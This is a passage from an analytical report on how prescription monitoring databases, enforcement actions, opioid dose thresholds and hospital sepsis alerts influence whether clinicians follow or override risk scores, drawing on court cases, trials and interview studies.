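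Bloomberg Law's *Medical Prescription Warrantless Searches Get New Challenge* reported that the DEA had already won access to Oregon's database in the Ninth Circuit and to Utah's in a federal trial court. Before the New Hampshire ruling, Oliva predicted that *Carpenter* would make courts more likely to require warrants for health data. The First Circuit did not require one in the New Hampshire case, but courts elsewhere are free to rule differently.

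New Hampshire's protection had a gap, because state law lets police inspect without a court order the drug records that doctors, pharmacists and hospitals keep. The PDMP mainly saves investigators work by bringing together prescriptions they would otherwise have to collect pharmacy by pharmacy.

### Comparing doctors with their peers

Agencies also use prescribing data to decide whom to investigate. When the US Justice Department created an opioid data unit in 2017, the attorney general said it would look for the doctors who wrote the most opioid prescriptions and count how many of a doctor's patients had died within 60 days of an opioid prescription. A 2013 Tennessee law required the health department to identify the state's 50 biggest prescribers of controlled drugs each year and ask them to justify the amounts. California's medical board matched death certificates from overdoses in 2012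 and 2013 with records from the state's prescription drug monitoring program, and opened investigations into several hundred physicians. For many of these physicians, no one had filed a complaint about the patients who died.

Prescribing rankings alone are a poor way to identify crime. If every doctor in a state halved the opioids they prescribed, one in ten would still be in the top tenth. Suppose a state has 10,000 opioid prescribers, 50 of whom prescribe unlawfully, and sends a warning to the top 1,000. Even if all 50 are on the list, 95 percent of the doctors warned do not prescribe unlawfully. A ranking also needs a fair comparison group, because a pain specialist will almost always prescribe more opioids than a dermatologist. And when nearby doctors stop treating pain, the doctor who accepts their patients moves up the ranking without changing how he treats anyone.

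A ranking can later become evidence at trial, as it did in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Parasmo* (2026). Frank Parasmo, a New York doctor, told an investigator in 2015 that the state medical society had written to him a couple of years earlier. The letter placed him in the top 10 percent of the state's physicians for oxycodone prescribing, and he said it had made him nervous. In March 2015 he put up a sign saying he would no longer prescribe opioids, but he kept prescribing them until at least December. A jury convicted him in 2021 of 32 counts of unlawful distribution.

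The judge had told the jury that good faith meant "acting reasonably", a definition that *Ruan* later made incorrect. In May 2026 the Second Circuit upheld the convictions anyway, by two votes to one, because it thought any properly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict. The majority cited the letter among the evidence that Parasmo knew his prescribing was improper, but relied much more heavily on what he knew about individual patients. One patient tested negative six times between June 2014 and December 2015 for the oxycodone he was prescribing her. Her sister told him that she was selling the pills, but he prescribed 90 more on 29 December 2015.

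PDMP data also contributed to the proof. In June 2012 the state monitoring programme notified Parasmo that the same patient had received 60 oxycodone pills from another prescriber, and he refilled her prescription that day. The notice was useful evidence because, unlike a ranking, it showed what he knew when he made a specific decision.

Judge Beth Robinson, who dissented, thought a jury might have believed that Parasmo was trying to treat real pain. He examined patients, ordered drug tests, wrote detailed notes and referred people to specialists. One patient had two metal rods in her back. The prosecutors had also told the jury, wrongly, that his belief in his prescriptions had to be reasonable. Robinson accepted that the evidence was enough to convict him, but thought a properly instructed jury should have decided.

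Judge Robinson treated Parasmo's own notes as a sign of good faith, while the majority pointed out that Parasmo repeatedly wrote that he would wean patients off opioids and then increased their doses. A written reason for an override is good protection if it explains what the doctor went on to do, but a note that records a danger is likely to help the prosecution if the doctor then ignores that danger when prescribing.

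### How 90 MME became a limit

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised primary care clinicians to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 MME or more unless they could carefully justify it. The guideline did not cover active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care.

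Higher doses are more dangerous. In the studies behind the CDC's guideline, patients on 50 to 100 MME a day had about 2 to 5 times the overdose risk of patients on less than 20, and patients on 100 or more had about 2 to 9 times the risk. But these ranges overlap, and they give no reason to think a dose becomes unsafe at exactly 90. The CDC's advice about 90 MME was also about raising a dose. For patients already above 90, it recommended discussing the risks and offering to taper if the patient was willing.

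Lawmakers and insurers found 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day an easy threshold to use. A 2018 Arizona law barred most new opioid prescriptions above it, with exceptions that included continuing an existing prescription and treating cancer. From 2019, Medicare's drug plans had pharmacists contact the prescriber when a patient's combined opioid prescriptions reached 90 MME a day, and plans could choose to block claims at 200 MME or more. Maine had already set a general limit of 100 MME, also with exceptions. These rules differ a good deal in how much they leave to the doctor, who can confirm a prescription when a pharmacist calls but cannot exceed a legal maximum unless an exception applies.

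In 2017 the inspector general of the US health department cited the CDC's advice about 90 MME when it searched Medicare's opioid records for suspicious prescribers. It used a stricter definition of a high dose, an average above 120 MME a day for at least three months, and excluded patients with cancer or in hospice care. About 500,000 patients met this definition. The inspector general then identified about 400 prescribers with unusually many patients who were on extreme doses or seemed to be collecting opioids from several doctors. This second step made the search more precise because it didn't treat everyone above a threshold as a suspect.

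The CDC objected to how others had used its 2016 opioid guideline. "No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing," a 2019 paper by Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who also wrote the guideline, said that some policies treated its dose thresholds as hard limits, which the guideline did not support. In the November 2022 revision, the CDC removed the figures of 50 and 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day from its formal recommendations, though the supporting text still said that many patients gain little from going above 50. The CDC also said that clinicians, pharmacies, insurers and governments should not impose the recommendations as inflexible standards of care, and that the recommendations should not lead to rapid tapering. The revision could not change state laws or insurers' policies, so each legislature or insurer had to decide whether to change its own rules.

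A high dose can still be evidence of unlawful prescribing. One of Parasmo's patients was taking sixteen 30 mg oxycodone tablets a day. Oxycodone counts as 1.5 times its weight in morphine, so her daily dose was

16 × 30 × 1.5 = 720 MME

This dose was eight times the CDC's old threshold, and her drug tests had shown heroin and other drugs he hadn't prescribed. A patient who has taken 95 MME for six years without trouble is also above that threshold, but otherwise has little in common with her.

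### When the pharmacy refuses or runs out

A doctor's prescription doesn't guarantee the patient will get the drug. The federal rule gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility" for the prescription, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills an improper one can face the same penalties as the doctor who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) therefore describes the system as having at least two gatekeepers.

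A second check makes sense because a pharmacist may notice things the doctor cannot, such as a dozen people arriving together with identical prescriptions from the same clinic. But the pharmacist usually hasn't examined the patient and may not have her full medical record. In the invented case, the pharmacist would see three prescribers and a high dose, but not the note explaining that two of the prescribers were covering for a colleague on leave. He could phone the doctor to ask, or refuse to fill the prescription.

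Pharmacies also have money at stake. In April 2025, Walgreens agreed to pay up to $350 million to settle federal allegations that it had filled millions of unlawful prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. A pharmacy rarely faces a comparable penalty for refusing a valid prescription, so a cautious company has good reason to refuse doubtful ones.

The drug may also be unavailable because of limits higher up the supply chain. Federal rules require distributors, the companies that supply pharmacies, to watch for orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart from a pharmacy's normal pattern. In 2022 the three largest American distributors completed a settlement of opioid lawsuits, worth up to $21 billion, that requires them to limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can order and to stop suspicious orders.

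These limits apply to a pharmacy's total orders, regardless of why each patient needs the drug. A pharmacy that takes on a new group of cancer patients might exceed its limit even though every prescription is sound. It can ask the distributor for a higher limit, but a patient may need her tablets before the distributor decides.

If she goes to another pharmacy instead, her Narx Scores may rise, as in the earlier comparison of two patients. A limit meant to prevent diversion can therefore lead to the pattern that the software treats as a warning sign of diversion.

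### Penalties without an injured patient

Unlike a malpractice claim, the official actions described here don't require an injured patient. The charges against Parasmo did not depend on proof that anyone had overdosed, and the DEA's findings against Ashraf included missing records, inadequate labels and an unlocked cabinet. The DEA also recently revoked the registration of a Pennsylvania physician assistant who prescribed controlled drugs without the written agreement with a supervising physician that state law requires.

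These penalties therefore change the earlier comparison between overriding a score and following it. Let *R* be the expected cost to the prescriber of official scrutiny if he keeps the dose, whether or not the patient comes to harm. Cutting the dose is now safer for him whenever

*p* × *O* + *R* > *q* × *F*

Even if the doctor is certain that the patient won't overdose, so that *p* is zero, *R* remains. One ordinary patient probably adds very little to *R*, but regulators look at a doctor's whole practice, so *R* can grow with every high-dose patient he accepts, including those he treats well.

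Doctors usually face no equivalent consequences for refusing to prescribe. A prescription that a doctor refuses to write leaves no entry in a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). Investigators can search the database for the doctors who prescribed most, but not for those whose patients went home in severe pain. A regulator could search for sudden drops in a patient's dose, but a drop might equally reflect a recovery, a change of treatment or a move to another state.

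Licensing boards can act on undertreatment. Oregon's board disciplined a doctor in 1999 for failing to treat patients' pain adequately, and the case attracted attention because such discipline was so unusual. Islam and McRae report that prescribers and dispensers perceive a greater legal risk in supplying too much pain medication than in supplying too little, and that perception seems right given what prescribing data can reveal.

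The size of *R* is much harder to estimate. Published decisions cover only doctors whom the government chose to pursue to the end, and most of them had done far worse than disagree with a score. Neither *Ball* nor *Parasmo* depended on a score. A doctor whom investigators question and then clear leaves no published decision, though the inquiry may have caused him months of worry and left him with a large legal bill. The process is also slow. Parasmo's appeal ended in 2026, more than ten years after he wrote the prescriptions.

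### The case for enforcement

Some doctors sell prescriptions or ignore clear signs that patients are selling the drugs, and complaints alone will not expose them. A patient who gets the pills he wants has no reason to report his doctor, and the people who later buy those pills may never learn the doctor's name. Prescribing data can reveal such a practice before anyone dies, while waiting for an injured patient would mean acting too late to protect some people.

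The *Parasmo* evidence shows why regulators can't simply accept a doctor's judgment. Addiction specialists, pharmacists, insurers and other physicians had warned the doctor in that case, and he continued prescribing. He didn't run a pill mill, a clinic that sells prescriptions for cash with little or no examination, but the Second Circuit held that the prosecution didn't have to prove that he did. Otherwise a doctor could avoid conviction by keeping good records and accepting insurance.

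Florida had many pill mills. In 2010, 90 of the 100 American physicians who bought the most oxycodone were in the state, and by 2011 only 13 were. Islam and McRae credit Florida's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) with an important role in the drop, but the timing makes that doubtful. Pharmacies began reporting to it only in September 2011. Two months earlier, Florida had banned most doctors from dispensing the stronger controlled drugs themselves, which would directly reduce how much oxycodone they bought, and police had been raiding clinics. The drop is good evidence that this kind of enforcement can close pill mills.

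The early research on PDMPs was mixed too. Islam and McRae cite one American study that found no difference in overdose deaths between states with and without the databases. Another found that the supply of prescription painkillers and stimulants fell where the programmes sent out unsolicited reports. Islam and McRae also note that heroin use seemed to rise in Florida after the crackdown, so a fall in prescribed opioids can overstate the benefit to health.

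Diversion is concentrated among few patients. In a study that Islam and McRae cite, 0.7 percent of patients obtained prescriptions from a suspiciously large number of prescribers. This supports targeted investigation, because a small group can cause a disproportionate share of the harm. But any broad rule about doses or rankings will mostly affect other people. Failed drug tests, reports that a patient is selling pills and requests for early refills are better grounds for suspicion than a high total. Investigators have to look at individual patients' charts to find most of these signs.

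## Does fear of investigation change what clinicians prescribe?

American doctors prescribed far fewer opioids as the 2010s went on, and many say that fear of the DEA and licensing boards was one reason. The effect of fear is hard to test because doctors also learned more about addiction in those years, the CDC published its opioid guideline, and states began to require checks of prescription databases, which take time and give doctors new information. Any of these changes could have reduced prescribing even if doctors had no fear of investigation.

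### What West Virginia prescribers described

Sedney, Haggerty and colleagues (2022), in *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, interviewed 20 opioid prescribers in West Virginia in 2020. Ten were primary care physicians and ten were specialists, including three orthopaedic surgeons, a pain specialist and a dentist. The researchers wanted to understand the effects of SB 273, a 2018 state law that limited most first opioid prescriptions to between four and seven days' supply. They grouped what they heard into four themes:

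- Fear of discipline. Participants feared losing their licences or going to prison, and most had heard of colleagues who got into trouble. Investigators had seized records and closed offices. Some of those doctors never faced a charge, but their practices did not recover. Participants thought that some of the disciplined doctors deserved it and that others were good doctors.
- A law that made the fear worse. Some doctors stopped prescribing any controlled drug, even those in the least restricted class. One participant recalled colleagues saying, "I'm not putting my license on the line."
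- Gaps in care. When a doctor stopped prescribing or lost his practice, his patients had to find someone else, often at a distant pain clinic. One specialist said he received several hundred referrals every time a physician was raided or arrested.
- A move to illegal drugs. Many participants believed that patients who lost their prescriptions turned to heroin. One had seen it directly, in patients who came to him for help after a year of using it.

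SB 273 exempted cancer patients and anyone already receiving opioid treatment on 1 January 2018, but participants said that doctors cut back on opioids for both groups. Some doctors may not have known about the exemptions, and better publicity would help them. It would not help others who may have known but still felt unsafe, because an exemption from the new limit did not restrict the powers that the DEA and the state board already had.

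In earlier work with state pharmacy data, the same team found that the average opioid prescription had already shrunk from 13.9 days' supply to 7.9 before the law was signed, and to 7.3 before it took effect. The law made no measurable difference to its main targets, days' supply and the number of first prescriptions. One participant said "we didn't need that law to be afraid", because arrests had already frightened doctors so much.

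Prescribing began to decline before the law, so the law didn't start the decline, but this doesn't show that arrests did. The CDC's 2016 guideline and a 2017 guideline from the state medical board also came before the law, and opioid prescribing was falling across the country. Most participants said that several influences, including the CDC guideline, had made their own prescribing more conservative. They more often said that other doctors had cut back sharply, though Sedney and colleagues suggest that some may have been describing themselves.

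The researchers chose participants to cover a range of specialties and places, which is called purposive sampling. This is a good way to find out how fear works. Doctors said, for example, that they felt policed by local pharmacists, whom they suspected of reporting them to the DEA. But interviews with 20 people from 10 of the state's 55 counties can't show how many doctors changed a prescription out of fear, or how much of the decline was due to fear. Of the 24 primary care physicians the researchers contacted, 13 never replied, and those with the most to say about the DEA may have been more willing to talk.

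*The Risk of Disciplinary Action by State Medical Boards* cites older surveys in which oncologists and primary care physicians named fear of discipline as a barrier to prescribing the pain relief they would otherwise choose. Formal action was rare, however. Drug Policy Facts' *Prosecutions and Administrative Reviews Of Physicians* quotes a study that counted 725 physicians who faced criminal charges or administrative review over opioid prescribing between 1998 and 2006, which is one in 954 of the physicians treating patients, or roughly one in 8,600 a year. The risk must have been higher for doctors who treated chronic pain, since many of the others rarely prescribed opioids. The count also leaves out inquiries that closed without a case, which were part of what the West Virginia doctors feared.

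### Record checks take time

A doctor in a crowded emergency department may skip an opioid prescription because she doesn't want to log in to a database. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, tried to measure this effect in Kentucky. In July 2012, the state began requiring prescribers to check its prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) database before prescribing the stronger opioids. Within a few months, the share of eligible prescribers registered with the system rose from about a third to 95 percent.

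The researchers used private insurance claims for emergency visits by adults under 65 to measure whether patients filled an opioid prescription within three days. They compared the change in Kentucky with the change in 34 states that had no mandate, allowing for the decline already under way in Kentucky's prescribing.

| Patients | Change in share receiving an opioid | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
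| All | −2.3 points | −9% |
| No opioid in the past six months | −1.5 points | −7% |
| At least one opioid in the past six months | −3.5 points | −11% |
| Three or more prescribers or pharmacies in the past six months | almost −9 points | −20% |
| Condition that clearly warrants an opioid, such as a fracture | no significant change | |
| Condition that clearly doesn't, such as low back pain | −6 points | −16% |

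When a patient has had no recent opioids, checking the database gives the doctor no reason to refuse a prescription, so Alpert and colleagues attribute any fall in these patients' prescriptions to the burden of checking. Doctors face the same burden with patients who have had opioids recently, but they also learn the patient's history. The extra fall in prescriptions for this second group, compared with patients who have similar diagnoses but no recent opioids, is the effect of that information.

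The extra fall was 1.9 points, and patients with recent opioids made up 38 percent of visits. Information therefore explains this share of the overall decline:

(0.38 × 1.9) / 2.3 ≈ 31%

The remaining 69 percent of the effect comes from the burden, or "hassle". Alpert and colleagues also calculate the split separately by diagnosis group, which attributes about half of the effect to information and half to hassle. That calculation is less reliable. For conditions such as fractures, it divides an information effect of 4.2 points by a total effect of only 0.35 points, so a group with 6 percent of the visits contributes more than half of the result.

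In *How Do “Must-Access” Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Address Opioid Misuse?*, Ukert and Polsky (2023) applied a similar method to several states. They also found that hassle explained most of the initial fall in prescribing after an emergency visit, but that information explained most of the reduction in long-term use. Only the broadest mandates had any effect.

These results suggest hassle as another explanation for the decline that West Virginia doctors attributed to fear, though the two are hard to separate. A doctor who fears the authorities might also prescribe less to patients with clean records, and the method would count this as hassle. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect the effect to be small, because Kentucky had been collecting prescription records since 1999 and doctors probably knew it. That is reasonable, but two-thirds of prescribers hadn't registered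 with the system before the mandate, and the same law tightened the rules on pain clinics and reportedly closed several. The 69 percent is best read as an upper limit on the effect of hassle, because it may include some fear.

The results for fracture patients don't show whether doctors were responding to hassle or to fear of investigation. Doctors may have kept prescribing to these patients because the benefit was worth the time, or because treating a broken leg was unlikely to prompt an investigation. But hassle may not be the only reason prescribing changed. Among patients with no recent opioids who did get a prescription, the number of days supplied fell by about 5 percent. Their doctors had already done the check, so writing a shorter prescription wouldn't have saved them time. Doctors may have become more cautious, or the mandate may have changed which patients received opioids.

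Hassle also can't explain what happened in the invented case. A prescriber who lowers a dose still has to write a prescription and check the database, so he saves no time. Hassle gives doctors a reason not to prescribe at all, and the evidence fits that pattern. Alpert and colleagues found no clear change in doses. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues' national study of PDMPs, *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that physicians gave opioids to fewer patients without adjusting the dose or duration. A dose cut for a long-standing patient needs another explanation, such as new information, a change of medical opinion, or fear.

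Some prescribers report prescribing more opioids after using a PDMP. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* (Peri, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2024) summarises surveys of 840 prescribers in which 37 percent reported an increase, and surveys of 2,877 prescribers in which 53 percent reported a reduction. The figures come from different sets of surveys, so we can't subtract one from the other, and both are self-reported. Still, neither hassle nor fear of investigation would produce the increases. Those prescribers probably found a clean record reassuring, as some clinicians in the Ohio emergency department did.

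### Letters about a patient's death

Jason Doctor and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in *Science* in 2018, of 826 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed controlled drugs to 167 people who later died of overdoses. The medical examiner, who investigates unexpected deaths, sent some of the clinicians a letter telling them that their patient had died and advising them on safer prescribing. The others received no letter.

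Over the next three months, patients of the clinicians who got the letter filled prescriptions for 9.7 percent less opioid, measured in MME, than patients in the comparison group. The clinicians were also 7 percent less likely to start a new patient on opioids, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose* (2018). A follow-up, *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient’s Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), found that the reduction was still 7.1 percent after four to twelve months, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 13.8 percent. By then the number of high-dose prescriptions was no lower than in the comparison group.

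This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the interviews, because the letters were assigned at random. It is less clear that fear was the cause. Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018) quotes the paper as saying that clinicians "may prescribe with greater care when they perceive they are being watched". But doctors rarely hear that a former patient has died of an overdose, and the news itself may have changed their estimate of the danger. In the terms used earlier, the letter could have raised *p*, the doctor's estimate of the chance of an overdose, or *R*, his expected loss from official scrutiny. The follow-up paper lists being observed, an instruction from an authority and a vivid reminder of harm as possible reasons.

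A later trial in Los Angeles County suggests that fear is not the whole explanation. Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024, *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*) sent 541 clinicians letters notifying them of a patient's death, all signed by the chief medical examiner and a public health officer. Half of the letters also included a plan for what to do when the next patient came in with pain. Clinicians who received the plan reduced their opioid prescribing by a further 12.9 percent. Both groups had the same reason to feel watched, so the additional reduction probably came from the practical advice.

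Neither trial shows whether patients were better off. Doctor and colleagues could not examine overdoses or other harms in Los Angeles, and the San Diego results cover only prescriptions.

### When the DEA shuts down a nearby doctor

If doctors fear investigation, action against one of them should change what the others do. In *Disrupting drug markets*, Soliman (2025) found that a crackdown on a single doctor reduced opioid dispensing across the county by 10 percent. The reduction grew over time, and dispensing did not rise in neighbouring areas. Discussing the results in the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), he counts about 200 actions against doctors between 2006 and 2014.

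Part of the 10 percent fall comes from losing the doctor's own prescriptions. About 1 percent of opioid prescribers prescribed nearly half of all opioid doses at that time, and the DEA was pursuing heavy prescribers. If the doctor had supplied a tenth of the county's opioids, his removal alone would explain the entire immediate fall. It is harder to explain why the fall grew over time this way. Other doctors may have become more cautious, but fewer people may also have started taking opioids, which would reduce demand in later years.

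In *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, Donahoe separates removal from deterrence more directly, but only for pharmacies and distributors. He used records of each one's opioid shipments to estimate how much a closed supplier would have provided, then compared that with the fall in the county's total supply. For every 100 pills a closed pharmacy would have supplied, the county's supply fell by 146. Other pharmacies therefore cut their own supply instead of taking over the lost business, which Donahoe attributes to deterrence. When a distributor closed, the county's supply fell by only 38 for every 100 pills it would have supplied, because lower-risk pharmacies switched to other distributors.

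Doctors might respond differently from pharmacies. In an unpublished analysis of Mingo County, West Virginia, Mathur found that the distribution of two common opioids fell as soon as the DEA began investigating a pill mill in early 2009, before the clinic was raided. The clinic was still open, so its closure can't explain why the fall began. But the fall may reflect more caution at that clinic rather than among other doctors.

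*Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes*, a conference paper, reports that physicians' Medicare claims fell after a peer was indicted for fraud. The paper concerns physicians who consistently overbilled, so a drop in their claims is welcome. The West Virginia interviews raise the question of whether enforcement also changes what careful doctors do. That can't be determined from a county's pill total, which falls by the same amount whether a missing pill would have been sold by a dealer or taken by a cancer patient.

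### What happened to patients

Mandates to check the database seem to reduce misuse. In the research Alpert and colleagues review, the mandates reduced indicators of opioid misuse by 8 to 26 percent. In their own data, Kentucky patients with no recent opioids made almost 15 percent fewer return visits to an emergency department in the following year. Among patients who had taken opioids recently, the share still using them long term fell slightly, by 0.66 percentage points from 23 percent. Insurance claims don't record pain, so patients who went without adequate relief would not show up unless they sought more care.

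The evidence on deaths is much less consistent. Of eight studies of PDMPs and opioid deaths summarised by Peri and colleagues, half found a reduction, and the rest found no change or an increase. A research brief from the libertarian Cato Institute (2022) concludes that, after states introduced the databases, extra deaths from heroin and fentanyl fully offset the fall in deaths from prescription opioids. Donahoe warns that such comparisons may be unreliable because Mexican heroin production was rising in the same period, which could have increased deaths whatever the states did.

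Enforcement against particular suppliers has a better record. Donahoe estimates that 540 DEA actions against prescribers, pharmacies and distributors prevented 5,948 overdose deaths between 2006 and 2014. Soliman also found that total overdose deaths fell, but that heroin deaths rose by 50 percent, with one extra heroin death for every two prescription opioid deaths avoided. Donahoe found no increase in heroin deaths, but those estimates rule out only an increase at least 54 percent as large as the fall in prescription opioid deaths, so they are compatible with Soliman's result.

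A fall in total deaths can hide harm to people who were already taking opioids. Soliman suggests that crackdowns save lives mainly by reducing the number of new users, while some existing users switch to heroin. The patient in the invented case has taken opioids for six years, so she is exposed to that risk and gets little of the benefit. Balestra and colleagues found that when doctors prescribed to fewer people under PDMPs, long-term users went to prescribers in other states and turned to substitutes.

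Forced tapering, in which a doctor reduces a patient's dose without the patient's agreement, could cause this harm. The West Virginia doctors described patients who arrived with a week's medication left, or with just enough to last until a specialist appointment. One physician had obtained the special permission then needed to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, purely to help patients whose doctors had tapered them by force. Another regretted that when the authorities closed a practice, nobody had planned how to taper its patients properly and treat their withdrawal.

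*After a Crackdown on a Pain Clinic, a Tragic Double Suicide*, an opinion article by Singer, describes two people who killed themselves a week after the DEA suspended a California physician's prescribing registration. He had been treating one of them for chronic pain, and had taken on other patients whose previous doctors had closed their practices or cut off their medication. The DEA had not formally charged him. The case shows how quickly a suspension can leave patients without treatment, but one case can't show how often suspensions or tapers lead to suicide.

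Measuring that risk means following large numbers of patients and comparing those whose doses fell with similar patients whose doses didn't. The comparison is difficult because doctors often reduce a dose when a patient seems depressed, misses appointments or fails a drug test, and such a patient may be more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Studying tapers that follow the sudden closure of a practice avoids some of this problem, because the closure was unrelated to any one patient's condition. But those patients also lost their doctor, so their outcomes can't show what a gradual reduction by a familiar doctor would do.

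### How to test the effect of a risk score

This research gives good reason to think that record checks and official letters reduce opioid prescribing, and some reason to think that fear does. But none of it varied whether the doctor saw a risk score, so it doesn't show that a high NarxCare score changes what doctors prescribe. McElfresh and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had tested whether the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) improved prescribing. The Veterans Health Administration's randomised evaluations covered a whole prevention programme, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of showing doctors a score.

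A hospital group could isolate the effect of seeing the scores by randomising its clinics. Every clinician would see the same pharmacy records in the patient's chart, so both groups would have the same underlying information and spend the same time getting it. Half of the clinics would also see the Narx Scores and the ORS. Randomising whole clinics would reduce the chance that doctors who share a patient tell one another her score. The researchers would also have to account for pharmacists, who might refuse a prescription because of a score the doctor can't see.

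This trial would measure the total effect of the score, but it wouldn't show whether doctors lowered doses because the score changed their minds or because they feared investigation. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask doctors how likely they think an overdose is and which dose they think is best for the patient, after they see the score but before they sign the prescription. If a high score changes their stated opinion, it has persuaded them, rightly or wrongly. If they think a stable dose is best but sign for a lower one, they are deferring. The researchers would have to keep these answers out of the medical record, because a doctor who worries about investigators won't write down that he thinks the score is wrong.

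A separate trial could test whether fear of review changes prescribing. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* describes a trial that offers a useful model. In 2015 Medicare identified the primary care physicians who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and randomly assigned half of them to receive three letters saying that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and was under review. The other half received letters about an unrelated regulation. Because Medicare's warning combined the comparison with the threat of review, an opioid version would need two kinds of letter, one with the comparison alone and one that added the threat. Any further drop in prescribing among doctors who received the second kind would be due to the threat.

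Both trials should follow patients for at least a year and record their pain, any overdoses and whether they still have a doctor. If the score works as Bamboo Health intends, doses should fall mainly among patients in real danger. If doctors are protecting themselves, doses will also fall for patients whose high scores are misleading, like the one in the invented case.

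## How do hospitals and insurers make disagreement costly?

Few overrides lead to a lawsuit or a licensing investigation, but an employer can make every one harder or riskier while leaving the final decision to the clinician. The employer can require a written reason or a superior's approval, discipline staff who miss a compliance target, or assign so many cases that nobody has time to review them properly.

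The time spent explaining disagreements adds up quickly. Suppose a nurse thinks that 20 of the alerts in her shift are wrong. If she can accept an alert with one click but needs three minutes to explain why she is dismissing it, dismissing all 20 takes an hour. This is like *R*, the burden of official scrutiny in the opioid case, because she bears it whether or not a patient is harmed. Losing an hour is much less serious than losing a licence, but it is certain if she dismisses the alerts.

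A rule that requires a superior's approval to override an alert takes away the nurse's formal control over the decision. If the superior is busy, the nurse may get back to her other patients fastest by following the alert.

When staff must explain in writing why they disagree with an alert, their reasons can show that the alert is faulty. A senior colleague who reviews the decision may also notice something that a tired nurse missed. But a hospital that asks for reasons only when staff disagree makes it easier to agree, and it learns nothing about the wrong alerts that staff accepted.

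### How a sepsis alert becomes an order

In many American hospitals, software scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, such as a fast pulse or abnormal blood tests, and alerts a nurse when the risk looks high. The alert is only a prediction, but the hospital's protocol then requires staff to act on it, typically with blood tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluid.

These steps overlap with SEP-1, the measure that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care. Nguyen and colleagues list its elements:

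- a blood test for lactate, which can rise when tissues are short of oxygen
- blood cultures before antibiotics
- broad-spectrum antibiotics
- a set volume of fluid for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate
- drugs that raise blood pressure if shock persists
- a second lactate test

Each step has a time limit, and missing one can make the whole case count as a failure. If staff completed each of six steps 90 percent of the time, and the misses were unrelated, only 53 percent of cases would pass (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The average hospital's compliance is about 49 percent. Not every patient needs all six steps, but the calculation shows how a hospital can score badly while doing most things right. A manager who wants a better score has to press staff on every step.

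Medicare publishes hospitals' scores on SEP-1, which covers patients with a diagnosis of sepsis, and from fiscal year 2026 also counts them in a programme that adjusts hospital payments. A hospital's score therefore falls if staff wrongly override an alert and skip a step for a patient who has sepsis, but not if they follow a false alert and give fluid and antibiotics to someone who turns out not to have it.

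The fluid requirement causes the most argument. It is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram patient, and that much can be dangerous for someone with a weak heart or failing kidneys. Medicare accepts a smaller volume if a doctor or another prescriber records the reason, so a nurse who sees the danger may have to persuade a prescriber to record it.

An emergency nurse in Nevada told the Associated Press in 2025 about a new patient whom the hospital's software had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of fluid. The nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis and raised the problem with his supervisor, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor stepped in.

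A cancer nurse in California told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that she had been sure a sepsis alert was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the patient's blood as the protocol required. This is one nurse's account of one patient, and it can't show how often this happens.

Some evidence supports pressing staff to comply. Nguyen and colleagues cite a large study of Medicare patients in which those who received the full set of steps were less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients who did not. Complicated cases are harder to treat on schedule, which may explain part of the difference. Randomised trials found no difference in deaths between generous and restricted fluid, but most of the patients had already received roughly the required dose, so the trials are weak evidence on whether the first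 dose is right.

The measure is also hard to apply consistently. Its time limits run from the moment sepsis begins, but reviewers in a study of three hospitals agreed on that moment in only 36 percent of cases. Nguyen and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to see SEP-1 as a documentation exercise.

### How often are the alerts right?

The poor results for the Epic Sepsis Model described earlier came from an older version, which Epic has since revised. Newer models from other developers have done better in published tests. One community hospital built a model from six clinical variables, using records of 10,792 hospital stays, 339 of them with sepsis. The model scored about 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 85 percent of the time.

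Even so, most of a model's alerts can be false when sepsis is uncommon. Suppose the hospital set its threshold to catch three-quarters of sepsis cases and wrongly flag a quarter of the other patients, which is roughly what a score of 0.85 allows. The model would produce 254 true alerts and about 2,613 false ones, so only 9 percent would be right. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more sepsis. Staff therefore have good reason to disagree with many alerts, even from a fairly accurate model.

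Whether patients benefit depends on what happens after the alert. Nguyen and colleagues say the community hospital's system contributed to a fall in sepsis deaths. In five emergency departments, a programme that combined automated monitoring with specialist nurses and remote consultations raised SEP-1 compliance from 68.4 to 78.3 percent, though the software's contribution can't be separated from the rest. Another system, Sepsis Watch, can send its output to a rapid-response nurse who has the specific job of judging the alert. Hospitals gave antibiotics sooner after adopting Sepsis Watch.

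There is still little evidence from ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies of AI in intensive care for heart patients, in which about three-quarters of the models had not been tested on outside data.

### naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

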